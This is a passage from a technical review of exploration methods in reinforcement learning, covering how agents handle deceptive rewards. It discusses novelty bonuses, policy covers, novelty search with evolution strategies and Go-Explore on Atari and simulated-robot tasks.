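Burda and colleagues found a case in *Montezuma's Revenge* where the bonus was too small. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player must save two keys and give up the immediate rewards for opening two easier doors. The RND agent seldom saved them, and the researchers concluded that its bonus for saving keys did not make up for the lost rewards.

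### Opening one lock and forgetting the other

Agarwal and colleagues compared PPO, PPO with RND, and their own method, PC-PG, on the two-ended lock. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 20.

| Method | $H=2$ | $H=5$ | $H=10$ | $H=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with RND | 15 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| PC-PG | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The bonus got PPO past the first trap but not reliably past the second. In the three longer versions, 29 of 60 runs succeeded, about as many as expected if each agent opened one lock at random and stayed with it. Visit maps from a failed run support this explanation. The agent explored to the end of one corridor, its policy soon became nearly deterministic, and it stopped exploring the other corridor. In the shortest version, where plain PPO never failed, the bonus seems to have hurt performance.

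This failure is closely related to detachment, in which an agent uses up the bonus on the way to a frontier, moves elsewhere and never goes back. Suppose that with $\lambda = 1$ and ten levels, the agent has opened the worse lock, which is worth 1, after visiting the first two levels of the other lock 100 times each. Returning to those two levels earns a bonus of 0.2, which is cancelled by a penalty of 0.2. The third level would give the full bonus of 1, but a random action reaches it only a tenth of the time. The trip is therefore worth about 0.1, much less than the open lock, so the agent stays where it is.

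Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem with bonuses of $1/N$. When several corridors lead away from the start, the agent strongly prefers the longest because it offers the largest total bonus. If two corridors are long, the agent may alternate between them, since exploring one makes the other relatively more novel. A third corridor can then remain unexplored for a very long time.

NovelD's formula reduces this dependence on length. If the number of visits falls steadily along a path, the differences add up to $1/N(s_{\text{last}}) - 1/N(s_{\text{first}})$, which is close to 1 for a path of any length from a familiar start to a new state. In MiniGrid, a family of grid tasks with sparse rewards and a layout that changes every episode, this bonus solved all 12 of the hardest tasks within 120 million steps. RIDE solved six and RND solved two. In the larger of the TACE mazes, which also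 had a near goal, NovelD left the near goal but often found nothing else.

### A stored cover of past policies

PC-PG stands for policy cover-policy gradient. The algorithm works in rounds and stores the policy from each one. Together, the stored policies form the cover, whose visitation distribution is the average of their own:

$$\rho_{\text{cov}}^n(s,a) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} d^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

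The algorithm begins each training episode by running a randomly chosen stored policy from the ordinary start. After a random number of steps, the policy in training takes over. Training therefore begins from a wide range of states, as Bhandari and Russo's theorem requires, even though the simulator always resets to the start.

The new policy earns a bonus for state-action pairs that the whole cover has seldom visited. In the theoretical version, the bonus is either 0 or $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest return possible when each reward is at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100, so no near goal can outweigh it. When states are too numerous to count, the algorithm describes each pair by a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$ and pays the bonus if

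$$\phi(s,a)^\top\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}\,\phi(s,a) \ge \beta,$$

where the matrix $\hat\Sigma_{\text{cov}}$ summarises the features that the cover has already seen. With one feature per pair, the left-hand side is proportional to the inverse of the visit count.

Keeping older policies prevents detachment on the two-ended lock. Even after one policy has opened the worse lock, older ones still lead part of the way into the other. Some episodes begin there, next to levels that carry a bonus, so the agent does not have to give up a known reward to reach them. The stored policies do not change, so new learning cannot erase the route. Agarwal and colleagues found that the policy cover visited both locks almost evenly. Go-Explore also addresses detachment, by storing states and returning to them before exploring.

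PC-PG also did well on a version of Mountain Car that gives a small penalty for every action and a reward of 100 for reaching the hilltop. PPO learned to stand still, PPO with RND succeeded with some seeds and failed with others, and PC-PG found a good policy with all five seeds.

### What the theorem assumes

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PC-PG finds a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, with $1/\varepsilon$ and with a measure of how varied the features are. For ordinary policy gradient, the number can grow exponentially with the horizon.

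The main assumption is that the task is a linear Markov decision process. Its rewards and transition probabilities must both be linear in features that the algorithm receives in advance:

$$r(s,a) = \langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle, \qquad P(s'|s,a) = \langle\mu(s'),\phi(s,a)\rangle.$$

The proof also assumes a finite set of actions and an agent that can return to the start at any moment. Any task with a finite table of states, such as the lock, meets the linearity condition because each state-action pair can have its own feature. For images, someone must supply suitable features or learn them by another method.

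If the task is not linear, the guarantee weakens by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2A\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the critic's mean squared error when it trains on the cover's states and the researchers test it on states that a good policy visits. With ten actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1, the allowance is about 447. The highest possible return is 100, so the guarantee would be empty.

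In one of the paper's examples, going left earns 0.5, while going right leads into a large tree of states with arbitrarily poor features. The theorem guarantees that PC-PG earns almost 0.5, but in a deceptive task the tree may contain a better reward that PC-PG could miss.

The experiments also went beyond the theorem by using PPO with neural networks, whereas the proof covers natural policy gradient with a linear critic. The perfect record on the lock is therefore separate evidence that a policy cover helps on a task where each state has a compact description.

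### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Adding a bonus to the reward makes one policy serve two purposes. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train two instead. In their method, DEEP, a task policy learns only from the task's reward and an exploration policy learns only from the bonus. During training, the agent draws its actions from the product of the two:

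$$\beta(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{task}}(a|s)\,\pi_{\text{explore}}(a|s).$$

If the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the exploration policy gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the agent chooses the first and third actions 47 per cent of the time each. The agent uses only the task policy in the final test, so a remaining bonus does not distort the result.

Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP in a long, narrow hallway where the agent controls a small ball. A goal near the start gives a reward of at most 0.1, and another at the far end gives 1.0. SAC, which explores by keeping its actions random, settled on the near goal. With DEEP, the agent found the near goal first and then moved on to the far one.

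A bonus of ordinary size added to the reward could also outweigh the nearby goal's reward of 0.1, so the hallway mainly shows that directed exploration helps. The benefit of keeping the bonus separate from the reward is clearer in four simulated control tasks, each with an easy version and one that requires exploration. Adding the bonus to the reward made SAC worse in two of the easy versions and two of the harder ones. DEEP never made SAC worse and often sped up learning considerably.

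DEEP depends on a task policy that keeps some randomness, because it draws several candidate actions from that policy and favours the most exploratory. An action the policy has almost stopped choosing rarely becomes a candidate. DEEP also needs an off-policy learner such as SAC, which can train on actions chosen by a different policy, so PPO cannot use it directly. In another hallway, with a tiny goal close to the start, SAC without DEEP found the goal sooner because its random movements kept it nearby.

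### When the bonus becomes the distraction

A bonus can act as a deceptive reward. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map with a task reward at the top and a corridor along the bottom. Red dots appeared at random places in the corridor at the start of each episode, so the corridor looked new every time. Over five seeds, PPO with RND collected less task reward than PPO without a bonus, because the agent spent its time among the dots.

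Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such dangerous situations still seem novel because they are hard to reach and so are rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, EIPO, treats the task's reward as a constraint. Let $J_E$ be the expected task reward and $J_{E+I}$ the expected total with the bonus. EIPO aims for

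$$\max_\pi J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

The best possible task reward is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task's reward alone and uses its return as a substitute. The exploring policy receives $(1+\alpha)r_E + r_I$ at each step, where $r_E$ is the task's reward and $r_I$ is the bonus. When the exploring policy earns less task reward than the second policy, $\alpha$ rises, which reduces the bonus's relative weight, and when it earns more, $\alpha$ falls. On the map with the dots, EIPO did better than both plain PPO and PPO with RND.

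This substitute could keep the agent trapped in a deceptive task. If the second policy has settled on a near goal worth 1 while the exploring policy searches elsewhere and earns 0, $\alpha$ rises and draws the exploring policy back. EIPO escapes only if the exploring policy finds the better goal first, or if the agent can explore without giving up the near goal. The map had a single source of task reward, so it did not test this case.

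### Attraction to noise

A bonus for prediction error rewards anything unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent stops exploring to watch static on a television. Burda and colleagues observed it in *Montezuma's Revenge* when they replaced RND with a bonus for failing to predict the next state. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could not predict exactly when it would cross between two rooms. The agent kept moving back and forth between them and scored 400 on average, compared with 8,152 for RND.

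Random transitions don't inflate the RND bonus, but observations that keep changing can. The red dots produced a bonus throughout training because their positions were always new. Count-based bonuses have the same weakness. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, the agent watched random digits instead of making a useful inspection.

RIDE's learned summary should leave out such changes, since the agent does not cause them. However, its bonus does not fade during training, because opening a door changes the summary in every episode. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents with bonuses of this kind may never maximise the task's reward alone.

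*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) revises RND to make its bonus more consistent. It replaces the target network's fixed output with a random sample from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyze precisely how the bonus converges. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold when one neural network produces them all.

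### Bonuses across Atari as a whole

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether bonuses help in general. They added several to Rainbow, an algorithm that learns action values from a buffer of past steps, and trained it on 60 Atari games. They compared the results with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it values most but occasionally picks one at random.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. In six other games known for difficult exploration, ε-greedy did about as well as the bonuses, and in *Gravitar* it did significantly better. Across the whole collection of games, the bonuses helped in some and did roughly as much harm in others.

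The researchers checked whether tuning or training length could explain the result. Designers usually tune bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the team retuned two of them on five other games. The team also extended training on the difficult games from 200 million frames to 1 billion. Neither change altered the conclusion.

The result is strong evidence against adding a bonus by default, but weaker evidence about deceptive rewards. An average over 60 games mostly measures how much a bonus hurts performance when the agent does not need it. Rainbow also replays old experience, so it can learn repeatedly from a lucky success that PPO would soon discard. Burda and colleagues, who used PPO, found large gains from RND in *Venture* and *Private Eye* as well as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

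The objection still applies when the agent uses PPO. Chen and colleagues compared methods on 61 Atari games by the probability that one scores higher than another. RND had a 0.49 probability of beating plain PPO, no better than chance, while EIPO with RND had a 0.65 probability (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). In the games where RND had helped, EIPO did about as well as RND, so it seems to have reduced the bonus's drawbacks while keeping its benefit. The gains were less consistent with ICM as the bonus.

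Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, replace novelty with the agent's own errors about reward. Their method, SEE, trains a separate exploration policy to seek a large temporal-difference error,

$$|\delta| = \left|r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right|,$$

which is the gap between the value the agent expected and the value it now estimates after one more step. The exploration policy aims for the single largest error on its path, not the sum, so it has no reason to prolong an episode to collect many small ones. At each step, the agent chooses between the two policies' proposed actions according to how much each policy prefers its own.

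Griesbach and D'Eramo tested SEE with 20 seeds per task under three kinds of reward: dense, sparse, and sparse with a penalty for every action. The penalty discourages exploration, much as those in the combination lock do. SAC with SEE performed well under all three without retuning.

In the nine-cell corridor, an agent that has learned the near goal expects 1 and receives 1, so the error there disappears and SEE no longer rewards returning. If the agent has reached the far goal once and still expects no reward there, the error is 6. Discounted to the start at 0.99 per step, that error is worth about 5.5 to the exploration policy, a strong incentive to go back. But before the first success, an agent that correctly expects no reward from the intermediate cells makes no error in them, so SEE gives it no incentive to move down the corridor. Griesbach and D'Eramo do not claim that SEE outperforms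 novelty bonuses when rewards are very sparse.

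## Simulated robots behind a wall: selecting for different behaviour

Novelty bonuses reward an agent for reaching individual unfamiliar states. An older approach from evolutionary computation selects agents whose behaviour over a whole episode differs from earlier behaviour. Researchers have tested this approach mainly on simulated robots that must get round a wall.

Such a wall can turn a sensible reward into a deceptive one. Suppose a robot moves one metre per step and at every step loses points equal to its distance from a target 10 metres ahead. The wall stands 3 metres in front of the start and extends 4 metres to each side.

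| Behaviour over 50 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Walks straight ahead and stays at the wall | −353 |
| Walks to the end of the wall and stops there | −406 |
| Walks round the wall to the target | −72 |

The complete detour is by far the best policy, but completing only half of it is worse than standing at the wall. An agent that improves in small steps therefore stays at the wall. The task has no separate near goal, but the spot in front of the wall has the same effect as one.

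### Novelty search step by step

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, a method they first proposed in 2008. It maintains a population of neural networks and repeats four steps:

1. Each network controls the robot for one episode. The algorithm reduces the episode to a behaviour description, such as the robot's final position.
2. The algorithm measures how far this description is from the most similar ones in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
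3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the description enters the archive.
4. The networks with the largest distances produce the next generation, with random changes. Reward plays no part in this selection.

The distance in the second step is the novelty score, an average over the $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ of the new description $x$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

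Suppose three earlier robots stopped 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 metres straight ahead, and $k = 3$. Another robot that stops at the wall, 3.0 metres ahead, has a novelty of 0.1. One that stops at the end of the wall, 4 metres to the side, has a novelty of 4.0, so it produces offspring even though its reward is lower. Once several robots have stopped there, the novelty of stopping there is low too, and a robot has to stop somewhere else to be selected.

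Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on robots in two mazes whose dead ends lead close to the goal. They compared it with selecting the robots that ended nearest the goal and with selecting robots at random. All three methods used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, selection for closeness in 3 and random selection in 4. In the easier maze, novelty search and selection for closeness always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

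They also evolved a two-legged walking robot. Across 50 runs, the robots walked 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres with selection for distance. More than 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

### How pursuing the objective can prevent reaching it

Lehman and Stanley argue that reaching a difficult goal usually requires intermediate behaviours, which they call stepping stones. An objective function scores behaviours by how close they come to the goal, but a stepping stone may score badly. An algorithm that keeps only high scorers therefore discards behaviours that could have led to the solution. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and escaping requires pushing them together first. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious an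 objective is, the less informative its gradient is.

Lehman and Stanley argue that the task limits what a robot can do, in reply to the objection that there are endless ways to be different and most are useless. Many different networks produce the same behaviour, and the simple behaviours soon run out. A walking robot can fall over in a limited number of ways, so eventually it has to take a few steps to do anything new.

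Their own experiment shows how much this reply depends on the task. When they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could always end up somewhere new by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for selection by closeness to the goal.

The results show that straight-line distance is a bad guide in this maze, but they don't rule out other objectives. A reward based on the remaining walking distance along the corridors would lead the robot out of the dead ends. But the designer must already know the route to write such a reward, and Lehman and Stanley argue that for ambitious goals nobody does. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, and suggest using an objective to refine the solutions that novelty search finds.

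### Novelty search with evolution strategies

The networks in these experiments were small, often with fewer than 100 connections. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Population* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) combined selection for different behaviour with evolution strategies (ES) and applied it to a network with about 167,000 parameters.

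ES adds random noise to a policy's parameters, runs each altered copy for a whole episode and moves the parameters towards the copies that did well. With $n$ copies, noise vectors $\epsilon_i$ of scale $\sigma$ and step size $\alpha$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $f$ is the total reward of the episode. The noise is in the parameters instead of the individual actions, but ES still follows the local slope of the reward, so it can get trapped just as a policy gradient can.

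Conti and colleagues tested three variants. NS-ES replaces the reward $f$ with the novelty score $N$. NSR-ES uses the average of the two, after converting both to ranks so that neither dominates because of its units. NSRA-ES uses a weighted sum,

$$w f + (1-w) N,$$

and adjusts the weight during training. It starts at $w = 1$, which is ordinary ES. If 50 generations pass without a new record reward, $w$ falls by 0.05, and each new record raises it by 0.05. The paper's pseudocode attaches $w$ to novelty instead, which would reverse the schedule.

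All three variants train several agents that share one archive. In each generation, the algorithm picks one agent to update, and more novel agents are more likely to be picked. NS-ES uses reward only to select the policy it returns, which is the one with the highest reward seen.

In the main test, a simulated humanoid earned reward for distance travelled in one direction, and a small three-sided enclosure stood open in front of it. The behaviour description was the humanoid's final position. In a second task without the enclosure, the humanoid could earn reward by walking in any direction. The table gives medians over ten runs. The two tasks used different reward functions, so their columns are not comparable.

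| Method | Selects for | With the trap | Without the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | Reward | 5.3 | 8,099 |
| NS-ES | Novelty | 16.5 | 6,011 |
| NSR-ES | Equal mix | 31.2 | 6,757 |
| NSRA-ES | Adaptive mix | 37.1 | 7,923 |

Robots trained with ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. Those trained with NS-ES escaped but made slow progress because they explored in all directions. Adding reward to the selection, as NSR-ES does, about doubled the score. On open ground, both NS-ES and NSR-ES did worse than ES, while NSRA-ES did about as well as ES, so adapting the weight between reward and novelty recovered most of the performance lost to exploring.

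The experiment does not separate the effect of novelty from that of training five agents together. Plots of the runs suggest that both helped. Some agents got stuck in the enclosure, which made that place familiar and encouraged the others to go round it. Five independent ES agents would probably not have escaped, because all ten ES runs failed, but nobody tested a novelty-seeking agent trained alone.

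The method also needs a lot of simulation. Each run tested 10,000 altered copies in each of 800 generations, for a total of about 8 million episodes.

### Behavior-Guided Evolution Strategies

A policy with random actions can end in different places from one episode to the next, so a single final position describes it poorly. The Wasserstein distance between two policies' distributions of final positions accounts for this spread, unlike a comparison of average positions.

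Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, build this comparison into Behavior-Guided Evolution Strategies (BGES). The method weights each altered copy $k$ by

$$(1-\beta)(R_k - R_t) + \beta\,W(P_k, P_t),$$

where $R_k$ and $R_t$ are the rewards of the copy and the current policy, $P_k$ and $P_t$ are their distributions of behaviour, and $W$ is a smoothed Wasserstein distance. In the experiments, BGES measured this distance from the previous two policies instead of a growing archive.

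Both deceptive tasks penalised the agent at every step for its distance from a goal behind a barrier. In the first, the agent was a point moving on a plane for 50 steps. In the second, it was a four-legged robot that had 400 steps and first had to learn to walk. Over five seeds, only BGES reached the goal in both tasks. The alternatives were ordinary ES, NSR-ES and NoisyNet-TRPO, a relative of PPO that explores by adding learned noise to the network's parameters. With the wall in place, ordinary ES did not learn to walk forwards.

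Pacchiano and colleagues present these results only as learning curves, with only five seeds. Their comparison with NSR-ES also changes at once both the distance measure and the set of earlier policies from which distance is measured.

If a policy is compared only with its recent predecessors, the agent could move back and forth between the ends of the wall and appear new each time. An archive prevents this, although it need not keep everything. Lehman and Stanley limited theirs to the latest 250 entries and still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. BGES learned to get past the wall in the point task whether it compared policies with one, two or five earlier ones, so cycling does not seem to have been a problem there.

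### Pushing a policy away from its recent versions

Novelty search and BGES need whole episodes to judge a policy. Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a term to the loss of an ordinary gradient-trained agent:

$$L_D = L - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\alpha\,D(\pi,\pi')\right].$$

Here $L$ is the algorithm's usual loss, $\pi'$ is an earlier policy, $D$ measures how differently the two policies act in the same states, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to $D$. To reduce the combined loss, the agent must earn more reward or act more differently from $\pi'$.

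Div-A2C compares the current policy with its five most recent versions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. Div-DDPG applies the idea to DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a policy to output the action to which its critic assigns the highest value. Div-DDPG measures the squared difference between the policy's current action and a stored past action. Both methods increase $\alpha$ by 1 per cent per update while the policies are too similar and decrease it by 1 per cent otherwise.

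Div-A2C also weights each earlier policy by its performance. In the "reactive" version, the weight runs from 0 for the best of the five to 1 for the worst. In the "proactive" version, it runs from −1 to 1, so the agent moves towards the best one. This stabilises training but could hurt when the reward is deceptive. If all five recent policies go to the near goal, the best is the one that gets there most reliably. The reactive version does not push the agent away from that policy, and the proactive version pulls the agent towards it. This may partly explain why Div-A2C often stayed at the near goal in the TACE mazes, if Wang and colleagues used the same weighting.

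Hong and colleagues tested Div-DQN, a version of their method for agents that learn action values, on large grids with a reward of 1 in the far corner. In the deceptive grids, small rewards were scattered in the middle, and collecting any reward ended the episode.

| Grid size | DQN, deceptive | Div-DQN, deceptive | Div-DQN, far reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 | 0.010 | 0.202 | 1.000 |
| 100×100 | 0.010 | 0.604 | 1.000 |
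| 200×200 | 0.010 | 0.208 | 1.000 |

These averages cover the last ten episodes, so they show how those episodes probably ended. The paper gives the small rewards as 0.001, but DQN's average of 0.010 fits a value of 0.01. If so, Div-DQN's 0.604 means six episodes ended at the far corner and four at a small reward, and 0.208 means two and eight. Div-DQN always reached the corner when there were no small rewards, so the size of the grid was not the obstacle. It did much better than DQN, but the small rewards still often misled it.

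In simulated robot tasks, ordinary DDPG often settled on a poor way of moving, such as a humanoid leaning forward until it fell. Div-DDPG began in the same way but later learned to walk for much longer. These tasks had no wall, so the robot needed a different movement instead of a different destination.

Choosing different actions need not get an agent round a wall, because different actions can lead to the same place. An agent that walks ten squares right and then ten up ends on the same square as one that goes up first and then right. A legged robot can change the timing of every step and still walk into the same wall. Conversely, two policies can agree almost everywhere and differ only at the end of the wall, where one turns the corner and the other turns back. That difference determines whether the robot gets past the wall, but it is tiny when averaged over all the states visited. Pacchiano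 and colleagues give this as their reason for comparing the outcomes of whole episodes, and TACE avoids the problem in a similar way by measuring the distance between visited positions.

### The choice of behaviour description

Someone has to decide which outcomes to measure. In the humanoid trap, the reward depends only on how far forward the robot gets. The behaviour description also includes its sideways position, and the robot must learn to move sideways to escape. If the designers had described each episode by the robot's posture instead, novelty search might have collected many ways of standing while the robot stayed inside the enclosure.

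Conti and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a description, like choosing a reward, builds in knowledge of the task. ES lacked this knowledge. A fairer control would have given it the same information, for instance through a count-based bonus for the robot's final position.

Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptions in their hard maze.

| Behaviour description | Result of novelty search |
|---|---|
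| Final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average |
| Position at 200 moments | No significant loss of performance |
| Final position, rounded to a 4×4 grid | Nearly always solved, after about 117,000 trials on average |
| Final distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

A coarse description of behaviour slowed the search but did not ruin it, because robots in distant parts of the maze still counted as different. Describing behaviour by distance from the goal did more damage, because a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path count as identical if they are equally far from the goal. A stepping stone may then no longer count as new.

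More detail can also do harm. In BGES's point task, the final state worked as a description, but a list of all the states visited did not, even though it is similar in length to the 400 numbers that describe 200 positions in the maze. One possible reason for the difference is that NEAT tries simple networks first and so finds regular routes before erratic ones, whereas BGES uses a network of fixed size. Distances between long lists may also be harder to estimate from a few episodes.

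For the four-legged robot, Pacchiano and colleagues used a different description of behaviour, the reward still to come at each step, because they found that the robot needed it to learn to walk. They therefore chose the description partly by trial and error on the task itself, and a researcher facing a new task would have to count such trials as part of the work the method requires.

Kistemaker and Whiteson studied the behaviour function in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* because the reasons for the method's success were still poorly understood.

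For Atari games, Conti and colleagues described behaviour using the entire contents of the console's memory, 128 numbers at every time step, rather than a description designed for the task. NS-ES beat ES in only 2 of 12 games. NSR-ES did better than ES in all five games where ES had settled early on a poor strategy, so even a crude description can help when the agent also follows the reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, all four methods scored 0.

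### Learned descriptions and adaptive mixing

One response is to learn the description. *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016) reports that learned descriptions outperformed both hand-coded and generic ones in increasingly complex simulated mazes. The approach is meant for many related tasks, so it helps less with a single unfamiliar one. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) instead removes the need for an archive, a nearest-neighbour search and any assumption about how to measure distance between behaviours, but it still needs a space of behaviours in which to look for novelty.

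Another way to limit the harm from a poor description is to use novelty only when reward stops improving. NSRA-ES does this, but its schedule can be too slow. In the game *Seaquest*, ES learned to shoot fish at the bottom of the sea and never came up for air, scoring 960. NSR-ES learned to surface and scored 2,330. NSRA-ES remained at 960 because the weight $w$ could fall at most four times in 200 generations, from 1 to 0.8. When Conti and colleagues let the weight change every 10 generations, NSRA-ES did as well as NSR-ES.

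*Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* introduces EyAL, which produces some offspring from the most novel agents and the rest from those with the highest reward, instead of blending the two scores. In the maze with the obstacle, the novelty share starts at 75 per cent. It rises by 10 percentage points whenever the best agent does no better than the previous generation's best, and falls by the same amount when it does better. An agent that has just rounded the obstacle can therefore survive on novelty alone. Under selection by reward, a single mutation would have to take an agent both round the obstacle and on to the exit.

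Once an agent has found the exit, the reward-seeking part of the population can shorten the route, which novelty search does little to encourage. However, one generation's best agent can outscore the previous generation's by chance, which lowers the novelty share even if the population is still trapped. NSRA-ES is less prone to this because it lowers the share only after a new record score. Both methods still require a choice of behaviour description, which in their robot tasks was the robot's final position.

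The need for so many episodes has led to a different line of work. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) applies novelty search to chemistry and materials science, where each trial may be a costly experiment. The method fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from inputs, draws one plausible version of that model, and chooses the input whose predicted outcome is furthest from those already seen. It found a wider range of behaviours than several competing methods did with the same number of trials. However, its largest inputs had 2,133 dimensions, far fewer than the number of parameters in the humanoid network. The user also still has to decide which outcomes to compare and how.

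A final position leaves out everything that happened on the way. More recent research, such as the trajectory search of Braun and colleagues (2025) and the trajectory measure of Zhu and colleagues (2026), uses whole trajectories.

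## Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall: returning to stored states before exploring

Novelty search keeps an archive of past behaviours only to compare new ones with them, but an archive can also supply starting points. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) proposed storing the states an agent has reached, returning to one of them, and exploring only from there. They tested the idea on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, two Atari games whose rewards are sparse and deceptive.

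### How the two games mislead

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND agent usually spent its keys on easier doors for immediate points instead of saving the two it needed for the last doors of the first level. A map in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* shows the easier doors in the middle of the level and the last ones on the bottom floor, on the way to the treasure room and the next level. In the first room, collecting a key earns 100 points and opening a door earns 300, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each gem in the treasure room is worth 1,000 points.

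Whether an agent should save its keys depends on its discount factor. Suppose the treasure room is 1,000 decisions away, a little over a minute of play, and yields 10,000 points. With a discount factor of 0.999, those points are worth about 3,700 when the agent decides whether to save its keys. With 0.99, they are worth less than half a point, so the agent is right to spend its keys at once.

*Pitfall* has 255 rooms and only 32 treasures. The highest possible score is 112,000, so a treasure is worth 3,500 points on average. Hazards such as rolling barrels take points away, and an untrained agent meets them long before it finds a treasure. If a wandering agent loses 100 points per episode, wandering raises its average score only if it finds a treasure more than once in 35 episodes. Ecoffet and colleagues report that the agent usually stands still or paces back and forth near the start.

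Reward clipping keeps only a reward's sign, which makes this worse because a treasure then offsets only one collision. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) rescaled the rewards instead when they trained their final policies.

### Derailment

A novelty bonus can attract an agent to a distant room, but the agent still has to get there. Ecoffet and colleagues call failures on the way derailment. Most algorithms explore by adding randomness to every action, including the actions on a route the agent already knows. If a route needs $n$ exact actions and the agent makes a wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, it arrives with probability

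$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* is about 70 decisions from the start, and an important item in *Private Eye* about 600. If any wrong action ruined the attempt, an agent that got 1 per cent of its actions wrong would reach the key half the time and the item once in about 400 attempts. An agent that got 5 per cent wrong would reach the key 3 per cent of the time and the item practically never. These figures are pessimistic, because an agent can recover from some mistakes in the real games.

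Less randomness lets the agent reach the end of the route, but its actions then vary little once it arrives. An entropy bonus has the same drawback because it encourages randomness equally in familiar and unfamiliar places. Derailment differs from detachment, in which the bonus that led the agent to a frontier has run out. A derailed agent still has an incentive to return but fails to follow the route.

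The evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a shelf, with no reward until it succeeded. PPO with a count-based bonus found no reward in 2 billion frames. In all 20 runs that Ecoffet and colleagues examined, the arm discovered how to touch the object and grasp it with both sides of its gripper, but in 18 of them it had grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it had touched it, even though the rarer state carried the larger bonus. This pattern fits derailment, but it would also appear if the network were slow to learn a difficult grip. Varying the randomness would separate the two explanations.

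### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore's exploration phase uses no neural network. It starts with an archive that holds only the opening state of the game. The algorithm picks a stored state, favouring those it has seldom visited, and restores the emulator (the program that imitates the Atari console) to that state. It then takes random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction. It adds each new kind of state to the archive, along with the route that led to it.

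Almost every screen differs in some detail from all the others, so the algorithm groups similar screens into cells. In 2019, it shrank each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and screens that looked identical at that size shared a cell. The later version chooses the image size and number of shades automatically. It tries several settings on a sample of recent screens and prefers those with a high value of

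$$O = \frac{H_n}{\sqrt{\left|n/T-1\right|+1}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells the sample fills, $T$ is the target number of cells, and $H_n$ is the entropy of the screens' distribution over cells, divided by its maximum. The score is 1 when the screens are spread evenly over exactly $T$ cells, 0.71 when they are spread evenly over $2T$ cells, and close to 0 when nearly all of them share one cell.

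The archive keeps one route per cell. A new route replaces the old one if it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps. During exploration, points matter only in this comparison. A new room enters the archive even if the route to it lost points, so the algorithm cannot learn to stand still to avoid the penalties in *Pitfall*.

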